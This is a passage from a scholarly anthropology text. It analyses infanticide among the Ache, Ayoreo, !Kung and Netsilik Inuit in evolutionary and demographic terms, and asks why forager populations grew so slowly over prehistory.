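A father's death put a child in particular danger. In 1988 Hill and Hillard Kaplan compared 171 Ache children whose parents both survived with 67 whose father had died and whose mother had taken another husband. Nineteen percent of the first group died before age fifteen, compared with 43 percent of the second. These percentages include deaths from every cause, including hunger and neglect, so they are not rates of killing. But Hill and Hurtado found that adults were more likely to kill a child whose father had died or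 whose parents had separated.

The Ache diet helps explain why fathers mattered so much. Women supplied only 13 percent of the calories, so a widow could not feed her children by gathering more. She depended on a new husband or on meat from other men.

The higher rate for girls is consistent with Hewlett's count of 55 Ache boys and 36 girls under fifteen. That count is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about one time in ten. Konner, in *Hunter-Gatherer Infancy and Childhood*, notes that foragers seem to have favoured boys more strongly where men supplied more of the food.

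### Who decided, and what reasons people gave

People other than the parents sometimes decided to kill an Ache child. In one account Hill and Hurtado recorded, a woman remembered that men in her band had killed her first baby because they did not want another girl. Other people described a man in a bad mood who killed a small boy for crying, and a child whom adults buried because it looked odd and other children laughed at it. People also complained that orphans were always begging for food. When an important man died, others might kill a child to accompany him in the grave.

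Only some of these reasons plausibly relate to how many descendants anyone leaves. An odd appearance may indicate an illness, and an orphan eats food that others have to find. But the man who killed a crying boy gained no reproductive advantage, as far as anyone can tell.

The Ache also killed adults often. In *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers*, Hawks reports that before contact they died from homicide and warfare at a rate of about one death per 200 years of life, compared with one per 3,000 among the !Kung. Some of the child killing may therefore have been part of a general pattern of violence that had little to do with family size.

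### The Ache interval test

Hill and Hurtado also asked whether Ache birth intervals were the best available, as Blurton Jones had for the !Kung. They adjusted for the mother's age and weight and for the early death of the previous infant. These adjustments dealt with reverse causation and some of the differences in condition between mothers.

Shorter intervals went with more child deaths, but the effect was much too weak to make the observed intervals optimal. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect would have had to be. Ache women had their first child at about 17.5. If a woman with 8.3 births had her last at 42, her births were about 40 months apart. With 24-month intervals, she would have ten births in the time it takes to have six at 40-month intervals. If 58 percent of children survive with 40-month intervals, the shorter interval leaves more survivors unless survival falls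 below 35 percent.

The Ache population was also growing fast, and in a growing population later births count less toward genetic fitness than earlier ones. Adjusting for this would make the predicted best interval between births even shorter, and so even further from the intervals women actually had.

Hill and Hurtado suggested that short intervals between births must have had drawbacks they did not detect, and that help from kin may have hidden some of them. Such help also means that the best interval differs from woman to woman. In an example from Blurton Jones and colleagues, a woman who lives with her mother and a childless aunt can manage having babies closer together than a friend who is an orphan.

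Another possible explanation is that the Ache had been living through a time of plenty. Hill and Hurtado calculated that even with births 48 months apart, two-thirds of children would have to die before adulthood to keep a forager population stable. No one has observed such high mortality in a traditional population, so they proposed that forager numbers had often grown fast and then crashed. If so, long intervals between births might have left Ache women with fewer descendants in the good decades before 1971 but protected their children in bad ones. This would explain the result, but it remains a guess because nobody has data on Ache births during a crash.

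The test also compared women who had children quickly with women who had them slowly. The slower women may not have been able to go faster, since thinner Ache women took longer to have another child. The observed intervals count against the simple claim that foragers' birth spacing maximised surviving children. They are weaker evidence that women departed from the spacing that best served their fitness, because no one has shown that the slower women could have had children at shorter intervals.

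### The Ayoreo and the !Kung

Ethnographers often describe when a society permits infanticide but seldom count how often it happens. In *Killing children*, the psychologists Daly and Wilson call Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy's study of the Ayoreo (1984) the outstanding exception. Bugos and McCarthy collected marriage and birth histories from the Ayoreo, who live in the dry forests on the border of Bolivia and Paraguay. The Ayoreo are a borderline case for a study of foragers because they hunted and gathered for much of the year but also planted gardens, and Hewlett lists them with the horticulturalists.

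Of the 141 births in these histories, 54 (38 percent) ended in infanticide. Other women attended an Ayoreo mother at the birth, and if she did not want the baby, they buried it at once. The sample is small. Hewlett gives the Ayoreo an average of 6.2 births per woman, so about 23 women would have 141 births in their lifetimes.

Hrdy and Hausfater, in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, report that, according to Bugos and McCarthy, Ayoreo mothers were less likely to kill a newborn as they grew older, and more likely to do so when food was scarce or the father gave no support. Young women often had several short unions before a lasting marriage, and some buried the babies of the early unions but reared those of the marriage. Infanticide may therefore have fallen with age partly because older women were more likely to have a reliable husband.

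Ayoreo women lost less of their reproductive lives to killing newborns than one might expect from the rate. Each buried baby took up roughly a year, counting the pregnancy and the wait to conceive, because no nursing delayed the next conception. An average woman had 6.2 births and 38 percent of newborns were killed, so she lost a little over two years in this way. Rearing a baby would have delayed her next birth much longer.

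According to Konner, !Kung mothers killed newborns in about 1 percent of births. Their stated aims were to improve the care and survival of the children they already had and to avoid rearing babies whose defects were almost certain to kill them. Hrdy and Hausfater cite Nancy Howell's earlier estimate of about 2 percent. Both figures may be too low, since a woman can describe a killed newborn as a stillbirth or not mention the birth.

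In the table below, the births and child deaths come from Hewlett, and multiplying them gives the number of survivors.

| Society | Births per woman | Children who died before fifteen | Survivors per woman | Children killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ache | 7.8 | 42.0% | 4.5 | About 14% of boys and 23% of girls before age ten |
| Ayoreo | 6.2 | 54.4% | 2.8 | 38% of newborns |
| !Kung | 4.7 | 49.4% | 2.4 | 1 to 2% of newborns |

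Of the three groups, !Kung women killed the fewest children and had the fewest surviving children. But the groups also differed in food, disease and much else, so researchers cannot judge whether infanticide helped or hurt by comparing totals between societies. Such comparisons also rest on few cases. When *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* appeared in 2007, researchers had published life tables based on interviews for only four other forager societies.

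According to Hrdy and Hausfater, Howell attributed the low !Kung rate of infanticide to long breastfeeding, which she thought prevented most badly timed births. That is probably right for the !Kung, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the !Kung and the Ache, because Ache births were also more than three years apart. The Ache often killed children because of a death or separation in the family, which spacing births could not prevent. Hawks notes that infanticide was much less common among African foragers generally and thinks cultures really differed in how violent they were.

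### Daly and Wilson's survey of 60 societies

To find out whether such reasons were typical, the two psychologists examined a standard sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an indexed archive of ethnographies. They published the results in their book *Homicide* (1988). For 35 of the societies, ethnographers had described circumstances in which people killed infants. The psychologists listed each circumstance once per society, which produced 112 entries, and sorted them by three questions that would matter in an evolutionary account: whether the baby was the husband's own child, whether it was likely to survive and thrive, and whether the parents had the means to rear it.

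| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful or unacceptable paternity | 20 | Adultery, a father from another tribe |
| Poor condition of the infant | 21 | Deformity, serious illness |
| Lack of means to rear it | 56 | Twins, an unmarried mother, a birth too soon after the last, a dead mother |
| Other | 15 | The infant's sex, among others |

Ninety-seven of the 112 entries therefore fit the theory's predictions. An earlier survey by Whiting and others, which Hrdy and Hausfater summarise, also supports the theory. In about a third of 84 societies, people killed infants with defects. In 36 percent of the 72 societies with enough evidence to judge, they killed a baby born too soon after its older sibling. This was most common among people who lived by hunting, gathering and fishing. But Whiting's team used the same archive, so the two surveys are only partly independent.

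The match with theory is also a fairly easy test to pass. The three categories cover most of the reasons anyone might give for not wanting a baby, including exhaustion, shame and poverty. If parents were simply protecting their own comfort, we would expect a similar list. The cases hardest for the evolutionary account to explain would be parents killing healthy, well-timed, legitimate babies whom they could easily feed, and there seem to have been few of those.

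Adultery gives a mother no genetic reason to kill a baby, because she is equally related to all her children, whoever their fathers are. Her husband has one, because he would be feeding another man's child. She gains from the killing only if he would otherwise leave her or withhold food from her other children. A killing listed under doubtful paternity may therefore be the result of a conflict that the husband won.

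The counts also depend on what ethnographers wrote down. A hurried observer might list only the most striking circumstance where a patient one would list six. For the other 25 societies, the lack of an entry may mean that people did not kill infants or that no one asked. The survey also did not measure how often parents in each circumstance kept the baby. A society that recognised twins as a reason for infanticide would have an entry for them even if most mothers reared their twins.

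### When killing a newborn leaves more survivors

Neither a list of reasons nor a count of killings measures fitness. For that, one has to compare what a mother could expect if she reared the baby with what she could expect if she did not. Ending her investment raises her expected number of surviving children when

s < a + b

Here s is the newborn's chance of growing up if the mother rears it, a is the improvement in her older children's combined chances if she does not, and b is the resulting increase in the number of surviving children she can expect from later births. Both a and b include any effect on her own risk of dying. A calculation of inclusive fitness would also add gains to her other relatives, weighted by how closely they are related to her.

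The following example is invented. A woman without a husband gives birth while her older child is two and still nursing.

| Expected survivors | If she rears the newborn | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0.40 | 0 |
| Two-year-old | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Later children | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.65 |

The newborn's 0.40 chance of surviving is slightly less than the combined gain of 0.45 to the other children, so killing it leaves the mother with more surviving children on average. Small changes reverse the result. If a husband's hunting raised the newborn's chance to 0.55 and changed nothing else, she would do better to rear it. The same is true if she were too old to have more children, since the gain would then be only 0.25. Rearing even a baby with a 0.10 chance of surviving leaves her with more surviving children if it reduces the expected number of survivors among her other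 children by less than 0.10.

The Ayoreo findings fit this condition. A young mother has most of her births ahead of her, so b is large, and a father's support raises s. But Hrdy and Hausfater conclude that the data could not distinguish mothers trying to preserve their own quality of life from mothers increasing their inclusive fitness.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare women who killed a newborn with similar women who reared one in the same circumstances, counting the surviving children each had over her lifetime. The difference in the example is a twentieth of a child. The number of surviving children varies much more than that from woman to woman, so detecting the difference would take thousands of families. Whole forager populations contain only a few hundred people, so their data could reveal only a large gain or loss.

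Even the basic facts are uncertain. Hrdy and Hausfater note that researchers must rely mostly on personal recollection or village hearsay, and that Bugos and McCarthy got evasive answers. Neighbours, missionaries and officials may also have exaggerated infanticide among people they despised. Slow neglect can go unnoticed, although it may have the same effect on a family as a burial at birth.

### Killing older orphans

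Killing older children fits the condition much less well. By Hewlett's figures, an Ache child who had survived the first year had about a 73 percent chance of reaching fifteen, and an older child's chance would normally be higher. A mother who lost an eight-year-old lost a child who would probably have reached fifteen, along with the years she had spent feeding and carrying it. Her other children would have to gain a great deal to make up for the loss. A father's death would lower the child's chances, but if this was mainly because other adults might kill the child, the lower chances cannot explain why they killed it.

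Hrdy and Hausfater list features that help distinguish the possible explanations. If parents kill to raise their own reproductive success, the killer should be a close relative, usually the mother, and the victim should normally be a newborn. If adults kill to remove a competitor for food, they should be more distantly related to the victim, whose vulnerability should matter more than its age. Ayoreo burials fit the first pattern. The killing of Ache orphans looks more like the second, since other adults had to feed the orphans and some complained about their begging.

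In several other primates, a male who kills another male's unweaned infant gains because the mother stops nursing and can conceive again sooner. A stepfather could not gain this way from the death of a child weaned years before. The death might still free some of the mother's time for his own children, but Hrdy and Hausfater doubt that anyone will be able to demonstrate this kind of infanticide in humans.

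A benefit to the whole band from having fewer people to feed is not enough to explain the killing of orphans, because selection for the good of the group requires isolated groups with little migration and frequent extinction, which Hrdy and Hausfater consider rare. The killer would have to benefit personally, but Ache hunters shared their meat widely, so each adult would have saved only a small part of what the orphan ate. That saving would have mattered even less if Hill and Hurtado were right that the forest period was a time of plenty.

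## The Netsilik Inuit and the killing of newborn girls

The Ache killed children of many ages, girls more often than boys. The Netsilik, Inuit who lived around King William Island in the central Canadian Arctic, killed newborn girls in particular. The best-known figures come from the Danish-Greenlandic explorer Knud Rasmussen, who lived among them for more than six months in the early 1920s.

### Rasmussen's count

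In *Across Arctic America* (1927), Rasmussen describes asking every woman in the settlement of Malerualik how many children she had borne and how many girls the family had killed. He recorded names as well as numbers. Eighteen marriages had produced 96 children, and parents had killed 38 at birth, all girls whom nobody had yet promised to marry. If half the babies were girls, the parents killed about four girls in every five. By chance, these couples might have had as many as 57 girls, in which case they killed two in three.

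Rasmussen also counted the people of all five Netsilik groups and found 150 males and 109 females. He concluded that the Netsilik would die out if the killing continued.

His two counts are hard to reconcile. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a population with 150 males should have about 143 females if both sexes die at the same rate. He counted 109, so about a quarter were missing. If every camp had killed four girls in five for a generation, there would have been only about 29. Hunting accidents and murders may have killed many men and made the shortage of females look smaller, but men would have had to die several times faster than women to explain the gap between 29 and 109. The Malerualik rate therefore can't have applied to all the Netsilik for long. Perhaps that camp killed more girls than others did, or the practice had recently become more common.

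Censuses of other Arctic groups also showed too few girls. According to *Infanticide and fertility among Eskimos* (Chapman 1980), researchers inferred from such counts that some groups killed up to 66 percent of newborn girls. *Inuit Sex-Ratio Variation* (Smith and Smith 1994) compares three explanations of the skewed ratios: population control, ethnographic error and parental manipulation.

### How error could exaggerate the rate

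Chapman argued that ethnographers tended to overestimate girls' ages compared with boys'. Most Inuit did not know their age in years, so visitors had to guess. Suppose a camp has 20 boys and 20 girls under fifteen, and a visitor lists six of the older girls as women, perhaps because they are already married. His census will show 20 boys and 14 girls, as if parents had killed 30 percent of the girls.

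This mistake counts some girls as women but doesn't change the total number of females. It therefore can't explain why Rasmussen found 41 more males than females across all ages, and it doesn't affect what the women of Malerualik told him about their own babies. Age errors probably inflated the highest estimates of infanticide, but they don't cast doubt on whether it happened.

### How much killing a population could survive

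Schrire and Steiger (1974), in *A Matter of Life and Death*, used a computer simulation to ask how much female infanticide a small population could survive. The basic condition is simple. A population holds its numbers if each woman has, on average, one daughter who lives to bear children herself:

births per woman × ½ × share of girls not killed × their chance of reaching motherhood = 1

The table gives the largest share of newborn girls that parents could kill without the population shrinking.

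| Births per woman | 40% of the other girls reach motherhood | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| 8 | 38% | 50% | 58% |

Moderate changes in birth or death rates move the limit from zero to more than half, so a simulation's result depends heavily on rates that nobody had measured well in the Arctic.

Chapman raised the limit by accounting for women conceiving sooner after a newborn dies. Suppose the next birth comes 48 months after a baby who is reared and 12 months after one who is killed. A woman with 20 reproductive years then has 5 births if she rears every baby, and about 5.6 if she kills 30 percent of the girls. The additional births replace a little under a third of the lost daughters. Chapman's simulated populations included this effect and survived when parents killed 30 percent of newborn girls. He thought higher reported rates reflected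 both real infanticide and mistakes about age.

*Peopling of the Arctic* (1987) simulates how people spread across the region. In the simulation, whether a population that practiced female infanticide grew or shrank depended on the assumed fertility and mortality. With high fertility, low mortality and no infanticide, the population occupied nearly the entire Arctic in 1,300 years. Adding 30 percent female infanticide made the population decline very slowly instead. But when fertility and mortality were both very high, the population grew fairly fast despite the same rate of infanticide.

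The simulations make it unlikely that any group killed two-thirds of its girls for generations, unless it had very high fertility or brought in wives from elsewhere. A rate near 30 percent is believable and close to the quarter of females missing from Rasmussen's count. The group's survival doesn't show that killing girls benefited the parents, because even in a growing population some families might have had more descendants if they had kept their daughters.

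### Food, hunters and the deaths of men

Anthropologists, including Milton Freeman and Balikci (*Female Infanticide on the Arctic Coast*, 1967), have debated why the Netsilik killed girls. One explanation is that the killings kept the population within its food supply. Famine was a danger. Rasmussen reports that, out of a population of about 250, 18 people starved at Simpson Strait three years before his visit and seven more elsewhere the year before it. Killing girls also slows population growth more than killing boys does, because the number of women limits the number of births.

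But as with the Ache orphans, a benefit shared by the whole group does not explain why individuals killed, because Netsilik parents who killed a daughter bore the whole loss themselves.

A second explanation is that parents wanted hunters, which is closest to what the Netsilik told Rasmussen. In winter they lived largely on seals, which men harpooned at breathing holes in the ice. On one day he describes, fifteen men hunted for eleven hours and brought home one seal. A man could expect only a few years at full strength, after which he relied on his sons. A daughter ate her parents' food until she was old enough to be useful and then married into another household. Nursing her also took at least three years, which delayed the next chance of a son.

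Imingarsuk, a woman of about sixty, had borne twenty children. She had killed ten girls in infancy, and four of her children had died of disease. When Rasmussen asked if she regretted killing the girls, she said they had been born before the boys, and that if she had nursed them all she would have had no sons. She was right about the timing, since nursing ten girls for three years each would have taken thirty years.

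The third explanation is that parents reared extra boys to replace the many men who died young. If so, the numbers of men and women should have been roughly equal, but the Netsilik still had 150 males for 109 females. Rasmussen found that men sometimes shared a wife because there were too few women, and that these arrangements often ended with one man killing the other. At Kunajuk, a settlement on the Ellice River farther west, he asked each man about violence and heard of several killings, nearly all of them over women. Killing girls may therefore have caused some of the male deaths it was supposed to offset.

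### Fisher's argument about sons and daughters

According to Ronald Fisher's theory of the sex ratio, parents who rear daughters will have more grandchildren when women are scarce. Every child has one father and one mother, so the men of a generation have, in total, as many children as the women. If there are fewer women than men, the average woman has more children than the average man. Selection will then favour rearing daughters until the shortage disappears. By the same reasoning, selection favours rearing sons when men are scarce.

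The numbers need not be equal if one sex costs parents more to rear. Fisher's theory predicts that parents across the population will spend the same total on each sex:

number of sons × cost of a son = number of daughters × cost of a daughter

*Preferential Parental Investment in Daughters over Sons* (Cronk 1991) gives the example of sons who require half as much parental investment as daughters. Selection then leads to 200 males for every 100 females. The average son has half as many children as the average daughter, but parents can rear two sons with the investment needed for one daughter. If sons require more investment than daughters, selection should lead parents to rear fewer sons than daughters.

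When a child helps its parents, it offsets part of the burden of raising it. Cronk notes that among red-cockaded woodpeckers, the young that stay to help their parents are almost always male, and parents produce more sons than daughters. A Netsilik son who brought his parents seal meat would have offset part of the burden of his upbringing in the same way. Competition between brothers, for instance over scarce wives, would increase the net burden of raising sons.

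By this formula, 150 males for 109 females would be expected if a son required about 73 percent as much parental investment as a daughter. That seems possible for people who lived by hunting. If parents everywhere had killed four girls in five, a son would have had to require only about a fifth as much investment as a daughter, which is hard to believe when both needed years of nursing.

Fisher's argument also weakens the idea that parents needed extra sons because so many men died. If half of all sons die on the ice before they marry, the survivors still father the whole next generation, so the average son, counting those who died, has as many children as before. Deaths in childhood are different, because parents stop investing in a child who dies. Cronk suggests that this may help explain why slightly more boys than girls are born in most societies, because boys die more often while their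 parents are still rearing them, so the average son takes less parental investment.

### What killing a daughter did to one family

The formula assumes that parents can choose a baby's sex without any loss. A Netsilik mother had to carry a girl to term before killing her, so sons would have needed a larger advantage to make the practice worthwhile. The following example uses the same 20 reproductive years and intervals of 48 and 12 months. It assumes that every reared child survives and that each daughter has 3 children. Each son then has about 2.2, because there are 150 men for 109 women.

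| What the mother does | Girls killed | Sons reared | Daughters reared | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rears every baby | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| Kills girls born before her first son | 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Kills every girl | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8.7 |

Killing every girl gives the mother 1.5 more sons but a third fewer grandchildren. To make up the difference, each extra son would have to bring in enough food to let his relatives rear 2.8 more children, in addition to the 2.2 he has himself. That is a lot to expect of a man who would soon have his own wife and children to feed.

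Killing only the girls born before the first son is much easier to reconcile with fitness. The mother loses about one grandchild on average and has her first son three years sooner. An early son could help feed his younger siblings as his father weakened, which might save enough of them to make up for the lost daughter. In the example, such a mother kills about 35 percent of her girls, close to the rate that Chapman's populations could survive. Nobody knows how many Netsilik families stopped killing girls once they had a son.

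The benefit would also differ between families. The biologist Robert Trivers and the mathematician Dan Willard argued in 1973 that parents in good condition should favour sons if good condition helps a son's reproduction more than a daughter's. Among the Netsilik, a man with two wives was usually an outstanding hunter. If such men's sons also tended to become successful hunters, their parents had more to gain from killing a daughter than a poor hunter did. A poor hunter's daughter would almost certainly marry, but his son might never find a wife. The theory predicts more killing of girls in successful families. Rasmussen's published totals do not separate good hunters from poor ones.

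Betrothal may have limited the killing of newborn girls among the Netsilik. Parents spared a girl if another family had already claimed her as a future wife, and families with sons had more reason to make such claims as women became scarcer. This resembles the correction that Fisher's theory predicts, but it worked through marriage arrangements within a lifetime and did not need genetic change.

### Support in old age and the missing test

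Sons may have benefited their parents without giving them more descendants. A speaker in Rasmussen's *The Netsilik Eskimos* (1931) explains that old people who could do no more took their own lives, partly to spare their relatives trouble. People who faced that prospect had good reason to want sons who could support them. But a woman of sixty will have no more children, so living longer adds to her fitness only if she helps her relatives rear theirs. Imingarsuk's sons had made her old age fairly comfortable, but a few daughters might have given her more grandchildren.

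Cronk knew of only one human test of whether parents who favoured the sex that took less to raise or helped more had greater reproductive success, and not just more wealth or comfort. The result was negative. Hrdy and Hausfater call infanticide "parental manipulation" when it raises the parents' lifetime reproductive success on average, and "social pathology" when it lowers the killer's fitness.

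Neither a shrinking population nor a surplus of men shows which term fits the Netsilik. Parents who killed girls could have left more descendants than their neighbours even while the whole group declined. If couples who killed daughters had fewer surviving grandchildren than couples in the same camps, with equally good hunters, who reared theirs, that would be evidence that the killing reduced the parents' fitness. The count would have to include grandchildren through both sons and daughters, as well as any younger siblings whom the sons' hunting kept alive.

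Parents who reared a daughter promised in marriage may have had better connections or more food than other couples, so comparing the two groups could mislead. A fairer comparison would follow families with similar prospects before and after they gave up the practice. If those who began keeping their daughters had more grandchildren while hunting conditions and death rates stayed the same, the earlier killing had reduced the parents' own fitness.

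## Why forager populations grew so slowly

Most forager populations with recorded births and deaths were growing quickly. Prehistoric foragers cannot have done so for long, because they would soon have far outnumbered the people the world could feed. Anthropologists call this contradiction the forager population paradox. An old explanation is that foraging groups deliberately kept their numbers down. If this is correct, then for most of our species' history people reared fewer children than they could have, a departure from fitness far older than modern contraception.

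### What 1 percent a year would produce

A population that grows by 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, calculate that 100 people growing at this rate would reach the present world population in less than two thousand years. In 10,000 years they would double about 143 times:

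100 × 1.01^10,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^45 people

At 50 kilograms each, these people would outweigh the Milky Way.

Gurven and Davison found that twentieth-century hunter-gatherer populations grew by 1.1 percent a year on average, but long-run growth must have been far slower. Humans numbered perhaps 4 to 10 million about 15,000 years ago, when everyone still foraged. Even if the species had begun with only 100 people 150,000 years ago, average growth of less than 0.01 percent a year would have been enough to reach 10 million.

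A small difference in family size separates fast population growth from none. If half of all children survive to have children themselves, women who bear four just replace themselves and their partners. The five forager populations in Gurven and Davison's sample averaged 6.2 births per woman, which would leave 3.1 survivors and make a population grow by about 1.6 percent a year. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children and Parents*, simulates how forager families feed themselves when women have 6.1 births at three-year intervals or 4.5 at four-year intervals. One more year between births can therefore remove most of the growth, and hunger or longer breastfeeding could add that year without anyone intending it.

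### Restraint for the good of the group

In *The Population Problem* (1922), Alexander Carr-Saunders argued that early societies used abstinence, abortion and infanticide to keep their numbers near what their territory could best support. He thought that groups with such customs would outcompete those without them. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made a similar argument about animals in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), and the archaeologist Brian Hayden wrote about foragers in *Population Control among Hunter/Gatherers* (1972).

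The argument is weak because a woman who ignores the custom leaves more children than her neighbours. Suppose women who follow the custom rear two children each, women who ignore it rear three, and daughters behave as their mothers did. If one woman in ten ignores the custom at first, nearly half do so after five generations and more than 85 percent after ten. The whole group may then run short of food, but the shortage affects restrained and unrestrained families alike, so it does not restore the custom.

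The custom of restraint could still survive if groups that lost it died out fast enough for restrained groups to replace them. Gurven and Davison cite simulations in which a local band lasts 533 years on average. Ten generations take only about 280 years, so in this example the unrestrained women would usually have taken over long before their band died out. Foragers also marry into other bands and take their habits with them.

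Restraint is more stable when its benefits go to relatives. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, selection favours giving up children for others if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of surviving children a woman gives up, b is the number of extra surviving children other people rear as a result, and r is how closely she is related to those people compared with the population as a whole. If food limits the population, the food one child would have eaten feeds about one other child, so b roughly equals c. The rule is then satisfied only if the people who benefit are almost genetically identical to her. But b could be much larger than c if extra people would destroy the food supply itself, for instance by killing game faster than it breeds.

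Punishment can also make restraint worthwhile. If neighbours refuse to share meat with a couple who ignore the custom and have too many children, the couple may lose more children than they gain. A family that lives off its own land or stores bears the burden of an extra child itself, so having fewer may leave it with more surviving children, as Lack argued about birds, whatever the effect on the group.

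### Birdsell's estimate of infanticide

In 1968 the anthropologist Joseph Birdsell guessed that foragers in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago, had killed 15 to 50 percent of their newborns. He reasoned that a mother who moved camp often could rear only about one child every three years. His figure is the best known in this literature, but the demographers John and Bruce Caldwell objected in *Pretransitional Population Control and Equilibrium* (2003) that claims of such widespread infanticide rested on little direct evidence.

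Birdsell's range is close to what one would get by assuming that infanticide alone reduced growth from recent rates to zero. According to Gurven and Davison's figures, births would have to fall by 5 percent among the !Kung, 33 percent among the Hadza and 54 percent among the Ache for growth to stop. These percentages measure the gap to be explained, but they are not evidence that infanticide explains it.

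Infanticide would also be an inefficient way to slow growth, because a mother conceives again soon after a newborn dies. To slow growth enough, the five forager populations would need to rear 27 percent fewer babies on average. Suppose the next birth comes 44 months after a baby who is reared and 12 months after one who is killed. Parents would then have to kill about 58 percent of all newborns, or 37 percent of girls if they killed only girls, in addition to any killings already included in the recorded death rates. Observed rates range from 1 or 2 percent of newborns among the !Kung to 38 percent among the Ayoreo, so the average forager group would have had to kill a larger share of newborns than the Ayoreo did, unless it killed mainly girls.

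### Recurrent crashes

Hill and Hurtado suggest that forager numbers often grew fast and then crashed, in a saw-tooth pattern, which would explain slow long-run growth without any reproductive restraint. They estimate that if births were 48 months apart, growth would be zero when 67 percent of children died before adulthood. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result. A woman who gives birth every four years from 18 to 38 has six children, and if two-thirds of them die, two remain to replace their parents. The !Kung came close to zero growth with lower child mortality because many women stopped bearing children early or never had any.

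Low mortality in ordinary years, interrupted by disasters, fits human biology better than the idea that prehistoric foragers died much younger than recent ones, which would explain slow growth without crashes. Blurton Jones and colleagues report that Hill and Hurtado thought such early deaths unlikely because humans mature and age so slowly. If adults had usually died as early as chimpanzees do, selection would not have favoured bodies that last so much longer.

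The Ache show how fast a population can recover. After the epidemics of the 1970s, their numbers rose about 3.6 percent a year, from 338 in 1976 to 537 in 1989. Most were living at settlements by then, so forest groups may have recovered more slowly.

For a population that grows steadily between crashes, the balance is

years between crashes = ln(1 ÷ share who survive a crash) ÷ annual growth rate

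A population that grows 1 percent a year will stay level over the long run only if a crash kills 30 percent of its people about every 36 years, or half of them about every 70 years.

Gurven and Davison did a more detailed version of this calculation for ten small-scale societies with good records of births and deaths by age. Five were hunter-gatherers, three combined foraging with gardening, one had adopted a more settled way of life, and one herded livestock. They projected each population a year at a time from its survival and birth rates at each age. In catastrophe years, they multiplied the death rates of children and adults by chosen amounts. They then calculated how often such years must occur for long-run growth to be zero.

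The table gives the results for the hunter-gatherers, including the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Agta of the Philippines. A moderate crash triples child deaths and multiplies adult deaths by ten for one year. A severe crash multiplies child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty.

| Population | Growth per year | Births per woman | Births needed for zero growth | Years between moderate crashes | Years between severe crashes |
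|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung | 0.17% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 53 | 110 |
| Hiwi | 0.39% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 36 | 73 |
| Agta | 0.50% | 6.9 | 6.0 | 27 | 49 |
| Hadza | 1.38% | 6.2 | 4.2 | 7 | 13 |
| Ache | 2.64% | 8.2 | 3.8 | 4 | 7 |

A disaster every few generations would be enough to explain slow population growth among the !Kung and Hiwi. Explaining it among the Ache would require a severe disaster every seven years, which is too frequent to count as a catastrophe. It would mean that Ache death rates were usually much higher than the ones Hill and Hurtado recorded.

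Ordinary good and bad years also fail to explain the slow growth, because they reduce it only a little. A population of 1,000 that grows and shrinks by 1 percent in alternate years ends a century with 995 people. To slow the average hunter-gatherer population enough, birth and death rates would have to vary 32 times as much as they do between the societies in the sample.

Gurven and Davison think the most realistic explanation combines lower fertility, higher mortality and periodic population crashes. If the average hunter-gatherer woman had five births instead of 6.2 and mortality was 20 percent higher, moderate crashes every 60 years, rather than every ten, could account for the slow growth. Infection, hunger, long breastfeeding or deliberate limitation of births could each explain the lower fertility, and the model does not distinguish between them.

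### Is there evidence of the crashes?

There is little direct evidence of such crashes. Memories and other records covering about a century show no disasters of the required size among the Hadza, the Ache before contact, or the Tsimane, who forage and garden in Bolivia. Severe epidemics did follow contact with outsiders. In 117 outbreaks in Amazonia, an average of about 30 percent of people died, similar to the share who die in the model's most severe crashes. But these were often new diseases that small, scattered bands would rarely have encountered before contact.

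Modellers sometimes assume fewer or less severe catastrophes. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, on the settlement of the land mass that once joined Australia and New Guinea, gives each local area a 14 percent chance per generation of a catastrophe that kills half its people. With 28-year generations, such a catastrophe would strike each area once every 200 years on average, offsetting growth of only about 0.35 percent a year.

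Researchers may also see a biased sample of populations. A group that grows for decades and collapses in a few years spends most of its time growing, so an anthropologist who visits is likely to find it growing, and groups that died out cannot be visited at all. Colonial rule may have added to the bias, since the Hadza benefited when officials stopped neighbouring herders from invading their land. However, *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* notes that pressure from farmers and cities has often made forager groups shrink.

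Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, examined lists of Sámi taxpayers in northern Norway and Finland from the 1550s onward, when the Sámi still lived largely by hunting and kept a few reindeer for transport and as decoys. Their numbers grew by 1 to 3 percent a year for a time and then fell sharply. In Finland, one crash between 1577 and 1590 followed raids in a war between Sweden and Russia. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed a period of rapid growth, and the Sámi complained at the time of hunger and scarce game.

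This is good evidence that foragers' numbers could boom and crash within a few decades, long before modern medicine. The size of the crashes is less certain, because the lists count adult men who paid tax and include those too poor to pay only inconsistently, so a man could have disappeared from the list in a hungry decade without dying.

Archaeologists would probably miss such swings. They often estimate past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds in each period. In Wyoming and Colorado, this method gives growth of 0.04 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, generated artificial radiocarbon dates from it and applied the same method. The result followed the long-term average but did not show most of the booms and crashes. Steady growth in these estimates is therefore not evidence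 that families kept births steady.

They conclude that wild food sets the long-term limit. Forager numbers can grow quickly for a while, but their average can rise only if the environment becomes more productive. Populations may sometimes adjust to that limit without a catastrophe. In one very dry year, Hadza fertility fell to a rate equivalent to 3.99 births per woman, slightly below the rate that gives zero growth in Gurven and Davison's model. A run of such years could have stopped growth without mass deaths or any agreement to limit family size.

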